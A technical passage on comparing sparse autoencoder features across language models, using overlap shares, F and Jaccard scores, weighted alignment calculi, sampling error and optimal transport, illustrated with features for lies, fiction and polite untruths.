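$$F=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\,|C\cap G|}{|C|+|G|}.$$

The weight of disjointness is $1-F$. Recall is defined as 1 when C has no items, so researchers should first drop latents that never fire.

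A correspondence can also include an interval, as in $C\sqsubseteq_{[0.8,0.9]}G$, which means that between 80% and 90% of C's items fall under G. Matching programs usually return a single number $c$, and converting it to an interval makes its meaning explicit. If a low $c$ indicates uncertainty, the right interval is $[c,1]$. If it indicates that the concepts are very different, the interval is $[0,c]$. If $c$ is a noisy estimate, the interval is $[c-\varepsilon,c+\varepsilon]$.

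To apply these formulas to features, we replace the items with passages of text that both models read, and count the passages on which each feature fires. We don't have to compare the models' activation spaces.

Schopman, Wang and colleagues (2012) point out in *Instance-Based Ontology Matching by Instance Enrichment* that instance-based matching needs items associated with concepts in both ontologies. Such items are often hard to find, but this is rarely a problem with two models.

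### What to fix before counting

The overlap figures depend on what counts as firing. In many SAEs, a feature fires whenever its activation is above zero. A BatchTopK SAE, however, keeps only the highest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so a latent may fire on a word in one batch and not in another. *MetaSAEs* (2026) uses 5 million tokens to find a fixed threshold for each latent that roughly preserves its firing rate, so whether the latent fires on a token no longer depends on the rest of the batch.

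Different thresholds can also make two matching features look nested. Suppose two models represent the same feature, but one model's latent has a lower threshold. That latent fires wherever the other does and on some weaker cases too, so it looks broader. Researchers can check for this by looking at how strongly it fires on the extra cases. If it fires weakly on nearly all of them, the threshold may be the only difference.

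Comparing features token by token requires matching positions when two models split text differently. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does this by comparing the text itself. If one model's tokenizer keeps "1989" as a single token and the other's splits it into "198" and "9", the program extends the shorter piece until the two texts agree. It then keeps only the activation at the last token of each piece, so a latent that fires on "198" but not on "9" counts as silent. This worked for 992 of 1,000 texts with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Seven of the eight failures were in chat-style text, which might matter for monitoring conversations, though eight is a small number to generalise from. *SharedSAE* extends the method to more than two models.

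Counting whole passages avoids most of this. A feature fires on a passage if it exceeds its threshold on at least one token, however the model divides the text. The passages should be about the same length, because unrelated features will coincide more often in longer ones. Very short passages can stop a feature from firing. When Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, cut texts down to ten tokens on either side of the one where a feature had fired, many features no longer fired on their own examples.

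### Lies, fiction and polite untruths in 10,000 passages

Suppose both models read the same 10,000 passages. Model A's feature for untruths (D) fires on 400 of them. In model B, the feature for lies (L) fires on 150, the feature for fiction (R) on 250, and the feature for polite untruths (P) on 100. In this simplified example, no two of model B's features fire on the same passage.

| Feature of model B | Fires on | Shared with D | Recall of D | Precision | F |
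|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L (lies) | 150 | 140 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| R (fiction) | 250 | 180 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| P (polite untruths) | 100 | 60 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| L or R | 400 | 320 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| L, R or P | 500 | 380 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

For L, the recall is 140/400, the precision is 140/150, and F is 280/550. The other rows work the same way.

R, the fiction feature, is the best single match for D by F. A team that replaced its untruth probe with R would have a fiction detector that misses all 140 passages D shares with L. The union of all three is a much better match. It covers all but 20 of D's passages, though about a quarter of its own passages are outside D.

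Groups of latents also do better on real data. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared latents with attributes that people had annotated in bird photographs. With all four types of SAE it tested, groups matched the attributes better than the best single latent did.

However, F can increase when a group gains an imprecise latent. Adding a latent that doesn't overlap with the group raises F whenever the latent's own precision is more than half the current F. The group of L and R has an F of 0.80, so adding any such latent with a precision above 0.40 raises F, even if most of the latent's firings don't coincide with D's. Adding P, which has a precision of 0.60, raises F to 0.84 but lowers the group's precision from 0.80 to 0.76.

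L, R and P don't overlap, so their shares of D add up to 0.95. The lack of overlap also lets readers check reported figures. If R covers 45% of D, a feature that never fires together with R can cover at most 55% of it.

If the features did overlap, we would have to count their union directly and separately count the passages on which two features fire together. Atencia and colleagues show why with an example in which 90% of professors and 90% of professionals have free time. By the sets they list, none of the ten people who are both professors and professionals has free time.

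The best match also depends on the mix of texts. Suppose we swap half of the fiction passages for texts on which none of the four features fires. R now fires on 125 passages, 90 of them shared with D, and D fires on 310. L's recall rises to 0.45 and its F to 0.61, while R's F falls to 0.41. L is now the best match for D, although neither model has changed. The precision of L and R stays the same, because we removed R's passages inside and outside D in equal proportion. Recall is more sensitive to the choice of corpus because it depends on how common D's other cases are. Ideally, the corpus should resemble the texts on which the team will use the feature.

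### What a single score hides

Like correlation, F is symmetric, so it doesn't tell us which feature is broader. L has an F of 0.51 because it covers 35% of D and 93% of L's passages lie in D. A broad feature that covered 93% of D, with only 35% of its own passages in D, would have the same F. If we used L in place of D, we would miss about two thirds of D's passages. The broad feature would catch nearly all of them but would also flag many passages outside D.

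Knowing F gives only a minimum for the two shares, since each must be at least $F/(2-F)$. For L, this minimum is 0.34.

*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) lists several scores that researchers use for latents that fire together. The Dice score is the same as F. Jaccard overlap divides the number of shared passages by the number on which either feature fires. It equals $F/(2-F)$, so it always ranks pairs in the same order as F. The overlap coefficient ranks the candidates differently because it divides the number of shared passages by the number on which the less frequent feature fires. It gives 0.93 for L, 0.72 for R and 0.60 for P, so L is the best match for D by this score. In *An empirical study of instance-based ontology matching* (2007), Isaac, van der Meij and colleagues studied how the choice of score affects ontology matching results.

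Inants, Atencia and Euzenat, in *Algebraic calculi for weighted ontology alignments* (2016), found a further problem with F. Suppose there are 100 venomous snakes, 10 of them Brazilian, and no other Brazilian snakes. Every Brazilian snake is then venomous, but F is only about 0.2, so the two concepts count as about 80% disjoint. In our example, P and D count as 76% disjoint, although most of P lies inside D.

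Inants and colleagues therefore changed two of the definitions. Two concepts are equivalent to degree $a$ only if both shares are at least $a$, and disjoint to degree $a$ only if both are at most $1-a$. Under the new definitions, L is equivalent to D to degree at most 0.35 and disjoint from it to degree at most 0.07, which fits a narrow feature inside a broad one much better.

They also prefer intervals that run up to 1. An interval of $[0.9,0.9]$ rules out true subsumption, while $[0.9,1]$ means that at least 90% of the cases fit and true subsumption is still possible. For features, I think the upper limit is still worth keeping, because showing that L is narrower than D, and not the same, requires showing that L leaves out a good part of D.

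### From two shares to a named relation

If we keep both shares, each pair of features becomes a point in a square. The features are the same at the corner where both shares are 1, and disjoint at the corner where both are 0. The two edges where just one share is 1 correspond to "narrower" and "broader". Everything inside the square is partial overlap. A single stray passage can move a pair off an edge, so in real data almost any two features that share cases would count as partly overlapping.

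Useful categories need some tolerance. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) chose the following limits for pairs of latents in the same dictionary.

| Category | Larger share | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-like | at least 0.8 | at least 0.8 |
| Nested-like | at least 0.8 | at most 0.6 |
| Partition-like (Jaccard overlap also at most 0.1) | at most 0.2 | at most 0.2 |
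| Partial overlap | anything else | anything else |

By these limits, L is nested in D, while R and P each partly overlap it. The union of L and R barely counts as a duplicate of D. Adding P raises F but lowers precision below 0.8, so the union becomes a partial overlap. The limits are conventions, so it makes sense to report the two shares alongside the category.

Zhang and Wang applied them to pairs of latents with similar decoder directions. On average, 30% of the pairs in an SAE were duplicates, 15% were nested, 33% partly overlapped and 22% barely overlapped. So even within one SAE, the similarity of two latents' directions doesn't reliably show how much their cases overlap or whether one set contains the other.

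A lack of overlap also doesn't show whether two latents are related. L and R share no passages, but most pairs of unrelated features don't either. Zhang and Wang had GPT-5.6 Sol judge, from example texts, whether the pairs that barely overlapped despite having similar directions were two subclasses of one concept. It consistently classified 16% of the pairs that way, and for 51% there wasn't enough evidence to judge. In one of the clearer cases, the first latent fires on "they" and the second on "he" and "she". A second model can help. If L and R both lie mostly inside D, that is some evidence that they belong together, which neither L nor R would show alone.

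### Chains through a third model

Suppose one team has matched model A to model B, and another has matched B to model C. Combining the two matchings gives the correspondences from A to C, without matching those models directly, when the relations are exact, as they were for the popular writers and successful creators. It can fail completely when the relations are weighted.

The three features are called A, B and C after their models. A fires on 100 passages. B fires on 400, including 80 of A's, and C fires on 320 of B's 400. The weights from A to B and from B to C are both 0.8, but C may not fire on any of A's passages. This happens if the 80 B passages that C misses are the same 80 that A and B share, and C also misses A's other 20.

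Inants and colleagues worked out what we can still infer if we know both shares for each pair. Let $\alpha$ be the share of A's cases that lie in B, $\beta$ the share of B's cases that lie in A, and $\alpha'$ the share of B's cases that lie in C. Then the share of A's cases that lie in C is at least

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\max(0,\ \alpha'+\beta-1).$$

A covers 80 of B's 400 cases and C covers 320, so A and C could share as few as $80+320-400=0$ cases. The formula also gives 0, with $\alpha=0.8$, $\beta=0.2$ and $\alpha'=0.8$. If C covered 360 of B's cases, it would have to contain at least 40 of A's.

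The share of A that C contains can also have an upper limit. If C has no cases outside B, it can't contain the 20 cases of A that lie outside B, so it contains at most 0.8 of A. If C has 500 cases, it has room for those 20, and we can't infer anything from the chain about how much of A it contains.

The sizes of the features matter a lot. If A had 400 cases and shared 320 of them with B, the weights would still be 0.8, but C would have to contain at least 240 of A's cases, or 60%. So chains work tolerably well for features of similar size but badly for a narrow feature inside a broad one, which is what a split produces.

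If A and B are equivalent in the revised sense to at least degree $x$, and B and C to at least degree $y$, then A and C are equivalent to at least degree $x+y-1$. With links of 0.9, the guaranteed degree is 0.8 after two links and zero after ten. Disjointness also gives a bound. If 80% of A lies in B and C shares no cases with B, then C contains at most 20% of A.

In general, the exact answer is an irregular region within the square of possible shares. Inants and colleagues suggest enlarging the region to a rectangle, or dividing the square into a grid, to make longer calculations manageable.

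These limits are guaranteed only if all three models read the same passages. If they did and the records still exist, comparing A with C directly is easier and gives the exact answer. The calculus is therefore mainly useful when one of the models is no longer available, or for checking whether figures from several teams can all be true of the same corpus.

### Rare features and sampling error

The shares in the example are estimates from a sample of text. With 150 firings, the estimate for L is fairly good. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard measure of the uncertainty of a proportion, is 0.88 to 0.96 for the share of L that lies in D and 0.30 to 0.40 for the share of D that lies in L. We can write these as $L\sqsubseteq_{[0.88,0.96]}D$ and $D\sqsubseteq_{[0.30,0.40]}L$. They are decent evidence that L is narrower than D, with some exceptions.

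With 1,000 passages, P would fire about 10 times and share about 6 of those with D. The interval for its precision would run from 0.31 to 0.83, which is consistent with almost any relation between the two. Zhang and Wang required each latent to fire at least 20 times in their main analysis. That is a reasonable minimum for rough categories, but not for claims that one feature lies entirely inside another. If a latent fires 20 times, always inside D, the true share could still be as low as 0.86. Showing that the share is at least 0.99 takes about 300 firings, all inside D. For a latent that fires on one passage in 10,000, that requires about 3 million passages.

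Many latents rarely fire. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial data designed to resemble a language model's, has features with base firing probabilities from 40% down to 0.05%, so the rarest would fire about five times in 10,000 passages. Tian and colleagues studied only latents that fired at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and that still fired on most of their own examples after those examples were shortened. In the Gemma Scope collection, these two conditions excluded 51% of latents in dictionaries of about 65,000 latents and 79% in dictionaries of about a million. A report on how two large dictionaries correspond may therefore cover only a minority of their latents.

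Concepts can also be too rare for an SAE to learn. In the study of bird photographs, no latent properly matched "purple underparts", which *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* attributes to how few training photographs showed them.

Rarity alone can lower a latent's score. If a latent fires on 10 passages, all inside D, its Jaccard overlap with D is 10/400, or 0.025. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) classes a latent as new if its best Jaccard overlap with any latent in a reference dictionary is below 0.1. To check how often latents seemed new because they were rare, it compared each one with 20 random sets of the same size. The random sets often scored below 0.1 too, so the test exaggerated how many latents were new. Real latents still overlapped with the reference dictionary more than the random sets did.

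Very common features cause the opposite problem. If a feature fires on 60% of passages, it will contain about 60% of any unrelated latent's firings. Zhang and Wang correct for this by subtracting the feature's overall frequency $p$ from the share $r$ and rescaling:

$$\frac{r-p}{1-p}.$$

With this correction, an unrelated latent scores about 0, and one that fires only where the feature fires still scores 1. D fires on just 4% of passages, so the correction hardly changes L's precision.

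Searching for the best match adds another bias, since some pairs will match by luck. Suppose a latent fires on three passages, and the other dictionary has 16,384 latents that each fire on 4% of passages, independently of the first latent. On average, about one of them will fire on all three passages by chance. To avoid this bias, researchers can choose the match on one set of texts and measure it on another. In a test on artificial data, Zhang and Wang used 25,000 examples to choose the best match for each latent and a separate 25,000 to score it.

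The intervals above also treat passages as independent, but passages from the same document tend to be alike. Ten firings in one novel are much weaker evidence than ten firings in ten novels. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore resample whole documents. They draw as many documents as they started with, allowing repeats, and recalculate the shares. They do this many times to see how much the shares vary. In a simulation with well-behaved data, their 95% intervals contained the true values 94.5–95.5% of the time.

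Rare documents can make this method unreliable. Suppose one document in 1,000 would change the result a lot. A sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of including no such document. Resampling can't add the missing documents, so the interval will be too narrow. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that in an extreme case the interval has zero width and misses the true value. This is a serious concern for features such as deception, where the most important cases may be the rarest.

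One way to get more cases of a rare feature is to have a language model write them. To test how reliably latents fire, Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts on which a latent fired, had it write 10 similar ones, and measured how often the latent fired on those. In a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 of the latents they tested had highly accurate labels, but 82 of these fired on half of the new texts or fewer. Poor imitation doesn't explain the failures, since human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples.

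Running a second model on such texts would show whether its feature fires on them too. This wouldn't reliably measure recall for a broader feature like D, because the researcher chooses how many texts of each kind to include. But this test can find cases that a comparison of two features leaves out. In the example, 9,480 of the 10,000 passages activate none of the four features. If some of those passages contain lies, the overlap between the features won't show that both models' features missed them.

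## Matching groups of features with optimal transport

Overlap shares describe a pair or group of features that a researcher has already picked out. To compare two whole dictionaries, a program has to find the pairs and groups. Most methods give each latent a single partner, which doesn't work when a concept held by one latent is split across several in the other dictionary. Optimal transport lets a latent have several partners and calculates how much of it to match with each.

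### One partner per latent

The simplest method pairs each latent with the latent in the other model that it correlates with most. The one-to-one version in *Semantic Convergence* repeatedly picks the most strongly correlated pair still available, so early pairings can leave later latents with poor matches. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

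One-to-one pairing can still produce bad matches. *Convergent Learning* (2015) matched the units of two image networks twice, first allowing units to share a partner and then requiring one-to-one pairs. The two methods agreed on most units, but where they differed, the one-to-one match was often much worse. For example, if one network has six similar filters and the other has only five, one of the six ends up with an almost unrelated partner.

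Khosla and Williams (2023) point out in *Soft Matching Distance* that letting units share partners causes a different problem, because a network with many units then looks similar to almost any other network. In their example, two networks of three units each have nothing in common, yet both perfectly match a third network of six units.

A feature's best single match in another language model is often poor. *SharedSAE* trained a separate SAE for each of four models and paired each latent with the latent in another model that correlated with it most. For a typical latent, only about 15 of the 50 positions where it was most active were also in its partner's top 50.

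A split produces low scores even when nothing is missing. Suppose D's activation on input $x$ is $z(x)$, and another dictionary divides D's cases among several latents that never fire together. Each has activation $z(x)$ on its own cases and zero elsewhere. Suvorikova and colleagues measure activation similarity by the cosine

$$\rho_{jk}=\frac{\mathbb E[h_jh_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E[h_j^2]\;\mathbb E[h_k^2]}} .$$

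If one part accounts for a share $s$ of $\mathbb E[z^2]$, the numerator is $s\,\mathbb E[z^2]$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{s}\,\mathbb E[z^2]$, so the similarity is $\sqrt s$. With $n$ equal parts, each has a similarity of $1/\sqrt n$ to D, which is 0.71 for two parts, 0.58 for three and 0.5 for four. With a cut-off of 0.7, D would therefore have no match when it splits into four, although the four parts together reproduce it exactly. Pearson correlation, which subtracts the averages first, gives nearly the same values for latents that rarely fire.

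The same thing happens with the untruth features from the 10,000 passages. If we count each activation as 0 or 1, D's similarity is 0.57 to L, 0.57 to R and 0.30 to P. All three fall below 0.7, so model B would seem to have no counterpart for D, even though L, R and P together cover 95% of D's passages.

### How a transport plan works

Khosla and Williams use warehouses to explain optimal transport. Some warehouses have stock to send, others need stock, and each route has a cost per unit. The task is to move everything as cheaply as possible, and a sender may divide its stock among several receivers. In matching two dictionaries, the latents of one are the senders and the latents of the other are the receivers.

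In a small, idealised example, dictionary A has two latents, D and Q, where Q is a latent for questions. Dictionary B has three latents, L, R and P, that divide D's cases exactly, and its own latent for questions, Q′.

The first step is to give each latent a weight. Suvorikova and colleagues use the latent's energy, $\mathbb E[h_j^2]$, divided by the total energy of its dictionary. Because the directions have length 1, a latent's energy is the average squared size of what it adds to the reconstruction. We call the weights $a_j$ in dictionary A and $b_k$ in dictionary B. Suppose D has 0.40 of A's energy, Q has 0.60, and B's energy is divided as in the table below.

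The second step is to set the cost of moving a unit of weight between each pair of latents:

$$c_{jk}=2(1-\rho_{jk}).$$

The cost is 0 for latents with proportional activations and 2 for latents that never fire together. L has a quarter of D's energy, so its similarity to D is 0.5 and the cost is 1.

| Cost | L (weight 0.10) | R (0.20) | P (0.10) | Q′ (0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (weight 0.40) | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
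| Q (0.60) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The third step is to find the transport plan with the lowest total cost. A plan is a table of non-negative numbers $P_{jk}$, each giving the amount of weight moved from latent $j$ in A to latent $k$ in B. Each row must add up to $a_j$ and each column to $b_k$, so that all of A's weight is moved and each latent in B receives its assigned weight. The lowest-cost plan here moves 0.10 from D to L, 0.20 from D to R, 0.10 from D to P, and all of Q's weight to Q′. Its total cost is about 0.32.

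In practice, Suvorikova and colleagues add an entropy penalty and minimise

$$\sum_{j,k}c_{jk}P_{jk}+\varepsilon\sum_{j,k}P_{jk}\log\frac{P_{jk}}{a_jb_k}.$$

The second sum is zero if the plan ignores the costs and spreads every latent's weight in proportion to the receivers' weights. It grows as the plan becomes more selective. The solution has the form

$$P_{jk}=a_jb_k\,u_jv_k\,e^{-c_{jk}/\varepsilon},$$

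where $u_j$ and $v_k$ are factors that make the rows and columns add up correctly. Sinkhorn iteration finds them by rescaling the rows, then the columns, and repeating. The penalty guarantees a single solution that changes smoothly with the data, which the researchers need for their confidence intervals. The drawback is that every pair of latents receives some weight, however unrelated they are.

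Finally, we can convert the plan to fractions. Dividing D's row by D's weight shows that 25% of D goes to L, 50% to R and 25% to P. Dividing L's column by L's weight shows that all of L's weight comes from D. Like recall and precision, these fractions divide the same quantity by two different totals. However, they come from the plan, so they may not equal the shares of cases that the features have in common.

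### What a plan shows for splits and absorption

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the example works in general. If a group of latents exactly divides another latent's cases, and we consider only those latents, each latent in the group receives a fraction equal to its share of the energy. A latent with a quarter of the energy gets 25%, although its cosine is 0.5. The row and column sums alone determine the plan in this setting.

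They also analyse absorption. Suppose one dictionary has separate latents for "starts with S" and "short", while in a second dictionary the "short" latent has absorbed part of "starts with S". If "short" accounts for a fifth of the first "starts with S" latent's energy, the plan assigns 80% of that latent's weight to the second dictionary's "starts with S" latent and 20% to its "short" latent. The two "starts with S" latents have a cosine of $\sqrt{0.8}$, or 0.89, so a cut-off of 0.7 would record only a match, while the plan also shows which latent absorbed the missing fifth.

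The absorption result holds as the penalty approaches zero, and it assumes that the two original activations are proportional wherever both features occur. More importantly, both proofs cover only a few latents in isolation. In a full dictionary, every latent competes for the same weight, so a fraction of 20% may be unrelated to absorption.

### Direction, activation and effect

The costs above compare when latents are active, while the studies of dictionary size and random seeds mostly compared their directions. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the two measures can disagree completely, even when the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly.

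For one half of the proof, suppose that the model's activation varies in size but not in direction. One latent could represent sizes up to 2, and a second could represent larger sizes. The two latents have identical directions but are never active together, so their activation similarity is 0. For the other half, suppose that the model's activation is $z(g_1+g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are at right angles. One latent could add $zg_1$ and another $zg_2$. These latents are always equally active, so their activation similarity is 1, but their directions have a similarity of 0.

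A third option is causal similarity, which compares how the model's output changes when we remove each latent's contribution. If the output depends linearly on the activations, through a matrix $J$, the causal similarity of latents $j$ and $k$ is

$$\rho_{jk}\cdot\cos(Jd_j,Jd_k).$$

It can therefore never exceed the activation similarity. The matrix can also change the angles between directions a lot. If the output does not depend on what two nearly parallel directions have in common, but only on the small difference between them, the latents have opposite effects. Two directions at right angles can also have the same effect. For non-linear outputs, the formula is an approximation that is accurate when removing a latent changes the activations only slightly.

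The choice of measure also makes a big difference on real dictionaries. Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs with 64 latents each, trained from different seeds on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model. With a cut-off of 0.7, about 1% of latents had a counterpart when matched by direction, and about 30% had one when matched by activation.

Activation similarity seems the most relevant for a monitor, which depends on when a latent fires. On its own, it is weak support for reusing a steering direction, because steering depends on the direction's effect on the model.

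### Experiments on dictionaries of one model

The lopsided match between two latents for "mom", "dad" and "my" came from the TinyStories-1M experiments. A single entry in the transport plan accounted for 98.75% of the first latent's weight and 54.76% of the second's, so the second latent had about 1.8 times as much weight as the first. The first latent could therefore have supplied at most about 55% of the second's weight, and it supplied nearly that much.

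This doesn't show that the second latent covers more cases. Energy depends on the square of the activation, so a latent that fires on the same words about 1.34 times as strongly would also have 1.8 times the energy. The second latent does seem broader here, though, because words from the study's list of family terms accounted for 81% of the first latent's energy and 54% of the second's.

The difference between texts about animals and texts about families could come from changes in the latents' weights, or from changes in the costs because different latents fire together. When the plans were recalculated with only one of the two changed, the weights accounted for 64% of the difference in average cost and the costs for 36%. When every latent had the same weight instead, the difference between topics was only 1.5 standard errors from zero, compared with 15 standard errors when using energy weights.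 The two calculations measure different things, so this doesn't show that energy weights are better at detecting a given change, but it does mean that a comparison with equal weights can miss a change in how much the model uses each latent.

Energy weights have a serious disadvantage for rare concepts. In three larger models, with dictionaries of 3,072 and 6,144 latents, between 2 and 16 latents held about half the energy. Many of them fired on punctuation and common function words. The lowest-energy latents, which together held about 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40% of the total transport cost. A feature for a rare kind of deception would probably be in this low-energy group, and its match could be very poor without noticeably affecting the score for the whole dictionary.

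### Using the method on two different models

Suvorikova and colleagues compare dictionaries trained at the same place in the same model. The table summarises how much of their method would work between different models, which is an inference from their formulas.

| Part of the method | What it needs between different models |
|---|---|
| Activation costs | Shared inputs with matched positions |
| Energy weights | Nothing extra, but they are harder to interpret |
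| Direction costs | A map between the two activation spaces |
| Causal costs | Outputs that can be compared |

Activation costs depend only on the activations of both dictionaries on the same inputs, so they should carry over once a program has matched the positions where the two models read the same text. The overall size of the activations cancels in both the cosine and the normalised weights, so it doesn't matter that typical activation sizes in the four models that *SharedSAE* studied differ by three orders of magnitude. Resampling documents to estimate uncertainty should also work, provided both models read every resampled document.

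A latent's weight is its share of its own dictionary's energy. If model B has a few very high-energy latents for punctuation and model A doesn't, every other latent in B gets a smaller weight. The plan would then have to match D with latents that have less total weight than D, even if they cover exactly the same cases. Repeating the calculation with other weights, such as how often each latent fires, would show which matches depend on the choice of weights.

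Directions in different models can't be compared directly. Three of the *SharedSAE* models have activations with 2,048 entries and one has 1,152, so the cosine between a direction in one of the three and a direction in the fourth is undefined. Even if two models have the same number of entries, entry 5 in one has no particular connection to entry 5 in the other. A researcher could fit a linear map between the spaces on shared inputs, but a poor match might then be caused by the map rather than by a difference between the features.

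Gromov-Wasserstein distance, a variant of optimal transport, does not need the map because it compares distances within each space. The method searches for a plan that sends latents that are close together in A to latents that are close together in B. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) used it to compare layers of language models on 256 passages, and the results agreed closely with those of a standard similarity measure. But distances alone may not identify individual features. If both models represent the months as an evenly spaced ring, a plan that matches January with April, February with May and so on preserves every distance.

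Causal costs require outputs with a common meaning, such as the probabilities that two models assign to the same answers. If both outputs depend linearly on the activations, the formula for causal similarity still holds, with each model's matrix applied to its own direction. Activation similarity would then remain an upper limit.

### Soft matching and semantic optimal transport

Soft matching, Khosla and Williams's method, gives every unit in a network the same weight. If the two networks have equal numbers of units, the best plan is a one-to-one pairing, so soft matching can't represent a split between dictionaries of the same size. If the sizes differ, some units must have several partners. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) uses this to match neurons with mixtures of neurons in layers of different widths.

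Those mixtures needn't correspond to real splits. In the small example, equal weights would give D and Q 0.5 each and the four latents of dictionary B 0.25 each. D would have enough weight for only two of L, R and P, so Q would have to supply the remaining 0.25. Energy weights avoid this in the example because the parts of a split have the same total energy as the whole.

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, use transport at a different stage, to compare pairs of latents. They represent each latent by the contexts where it is most active, weighted by its activation there. For latents from two layers, they describe all these contexts by the activations of one layer and calculate the cost of turning one latent's collection of contexts into the other's. They then match each latent to the single latent with the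 lowest cost.

They tested this on different layers of the same model. A language model wrote a caption for each latent in 100 matched pairs and judged whether the two captions in each pair were similar. The table gives the percentage of pairs judged similar for Gemma-2-2B.

| Layers | Semantic transport | Cosine between directions | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 13 | 58.6% | 20.4% | 27.2% |
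| 12 and 25 | 33.6% | 10.0% | 13.0% |
| 0 and 25 | 34.8% | 8.4% | 11.6% |

The advantage was much smaller for neighbouring layers of GPT-2, at 68.2% compared with 66.2% for cosine matching. The researchers also replaced latents with their matches and measured how well Gemma still predicted text. For layers 12 and 13, the prediction loss was 2.7478 with semantic transport and 2.7477 with cosine matching, so the better captions didn't lead to better predictions. The captions are good evidence that the matched latents respond to similar texts, but there's little evidence here that they have the same effect.

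The approach could probably extend to different models, because the researcher can describe every context by one model's activations. It would still have trouble with splits. If the contexts where D is most active are outright lies, D will look very close to L, and its weaker activations on fiction and polite untruths won't count.

### Does separating features reveal hidden agreement?

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) argue in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* that networks share features that comparisons of raw neurons hide. If so, all these methods would have more to find. Two networks can represent the same features but mix them differently across their neurons. If each neuron in one network represents a single feature and each neuron in the other mixes $n$ features equally, the best pairs of neurons have a correlation of only $1/\sqrt n$.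 This is the same factor as for a split, because in both cases one item in the pair is one of $n$ equal components of the other.

They prove that perfectly recovering the features from both networks would raise the matching score to 1 if the features are sparse enough and the mixing is well behaved. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) derives similar reductions for several other measures, including linear regression.

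Longon and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that had to represent up to 64 known features with 8, 16 or 32 neurons. They trained pairs of networks from different seeds, then trained an SAE on each network. Comparing SAE latents instead of neurons greatly increased the soft-matching score for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, but lowered it for those with 8. The researchers suspect that the smallest networks had learned too few features in common.

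On image models, SAE latents raised the score at both tested layers of a vision transformer and at a deep layer of ResNet50, but lowered it at a middle layer of ResNet50. With linear regression instead of soft matching, predicting one network's latents from the other's worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons, except in the 32-neuron networks. The researchers suggest this is because the errors of two imperfect SAEs add up.

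The experiments on small networks show convincingly that mixing can hide shared features, because the researchers know what features those networks contain. For the image models, they acknowledge that the SAEs may have constructed new representations instead of recovering existing ones. The models in each pair also differed only in their seeds, so the experiments provide little evidence about how much two language models from different developers agree.

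### Weight that has nowhere good to go

Ordinary optimal transport has to move all the weight, including weight with no suitable destination. This problem didn't arise in the small example because the energies of L, R and P added up to exactly D's energy. In the 10,000 passages, if we again count activations as 0 or 1, D has an energy of 400, while L, R and P have 150, 250 and 100, for a total of 500. Suppose that the only other latents are Q with 600 and Q′ with 500, that Q′ fires only where Q does, and that neither ever fires together with an untruth latent.

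Q′ can take only 500 of Q's 600, so the other 100 must go to the untruth latents. The cheapest plan, without a penalty, is this one:

| | L | R | P | Q′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 150 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 100 | 500 |

This plan matches polite untruths (P) entirely to questions (Q), even though P and Q never fire together and D fires on 60% of P's passages. The plan assigns D's weight to L and R because they are more similar to D than P is, leaving only Q for P.

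Suvorikova and colleagues prove in general that if we divide both dictionaries into matching groups, the weight that must cross between groups is at least half the sum of the absolute differences in the groups' weights. Here the untruth groups differ by 0.1 of the total weight, as do the question groups, so at least 0.1 must cross. Rare features are especially vulnerable to this. In a dictionary of 3,072 latents, a surplus of 1% of the total weight in the punctuation latents equals the combined weight of about 30 average latents, and it must be matched to latents outside the punctuation group.

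Partial optimal transport can leave some of the weight unmatched. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a version in which the researcher sets the amount to move. Another version sets a penalty for leaving weight unmatched. *Take It or Leave It* (2026) shows the trade-off in choosing this penalty, using wave measurements from two instruments. With a low penalty, the method left out measurements that did correspond, and with a high penalty it matched ones that didn't. The paper's solution is to set different penalties for different items.

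In the untruth example, suppose the penalty for leaving a unit unmatched is the same on each side. If the penalty is between about 0.43 and 1, P and the surplus from Q stay unmatched. If it is lower, D loses its partners too. Partial transport improves the matching by leaving P without a partner instead of giving it a wrong one. But no single penalty recovers P's real connection to D, because matching all of D's weight to L and R has a lower transport cost.

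The entropy penalty also affects the fractions. Comparing a dictionary with itself shows how much, because ideally all of each latent's weight would stay with that latent. Suvorikova and colleagues report how much of the weight stayed in this comparison.

| Model | Penalty $\varepsilon=0.10$ | Penalty $\varepsilon=0.30$ |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | nearly 100% | 69% |
| TinyStories-33M | 73–76% | 36–37% |
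| GPT-2 small | 77–81% | 30–34% |
| Pythia-160M | 28–29% | 15% |

When Pythia-160M is compared with itself, even the smaller penalty spreads more than 70% of the weight over other latents. At that setting, a latent's best partner in another model might be an excellent match even if it receives only 25% of the weight. Researchers should run this self-comparison before interpreting any fractions, and repeat the main comparison with several penalties.

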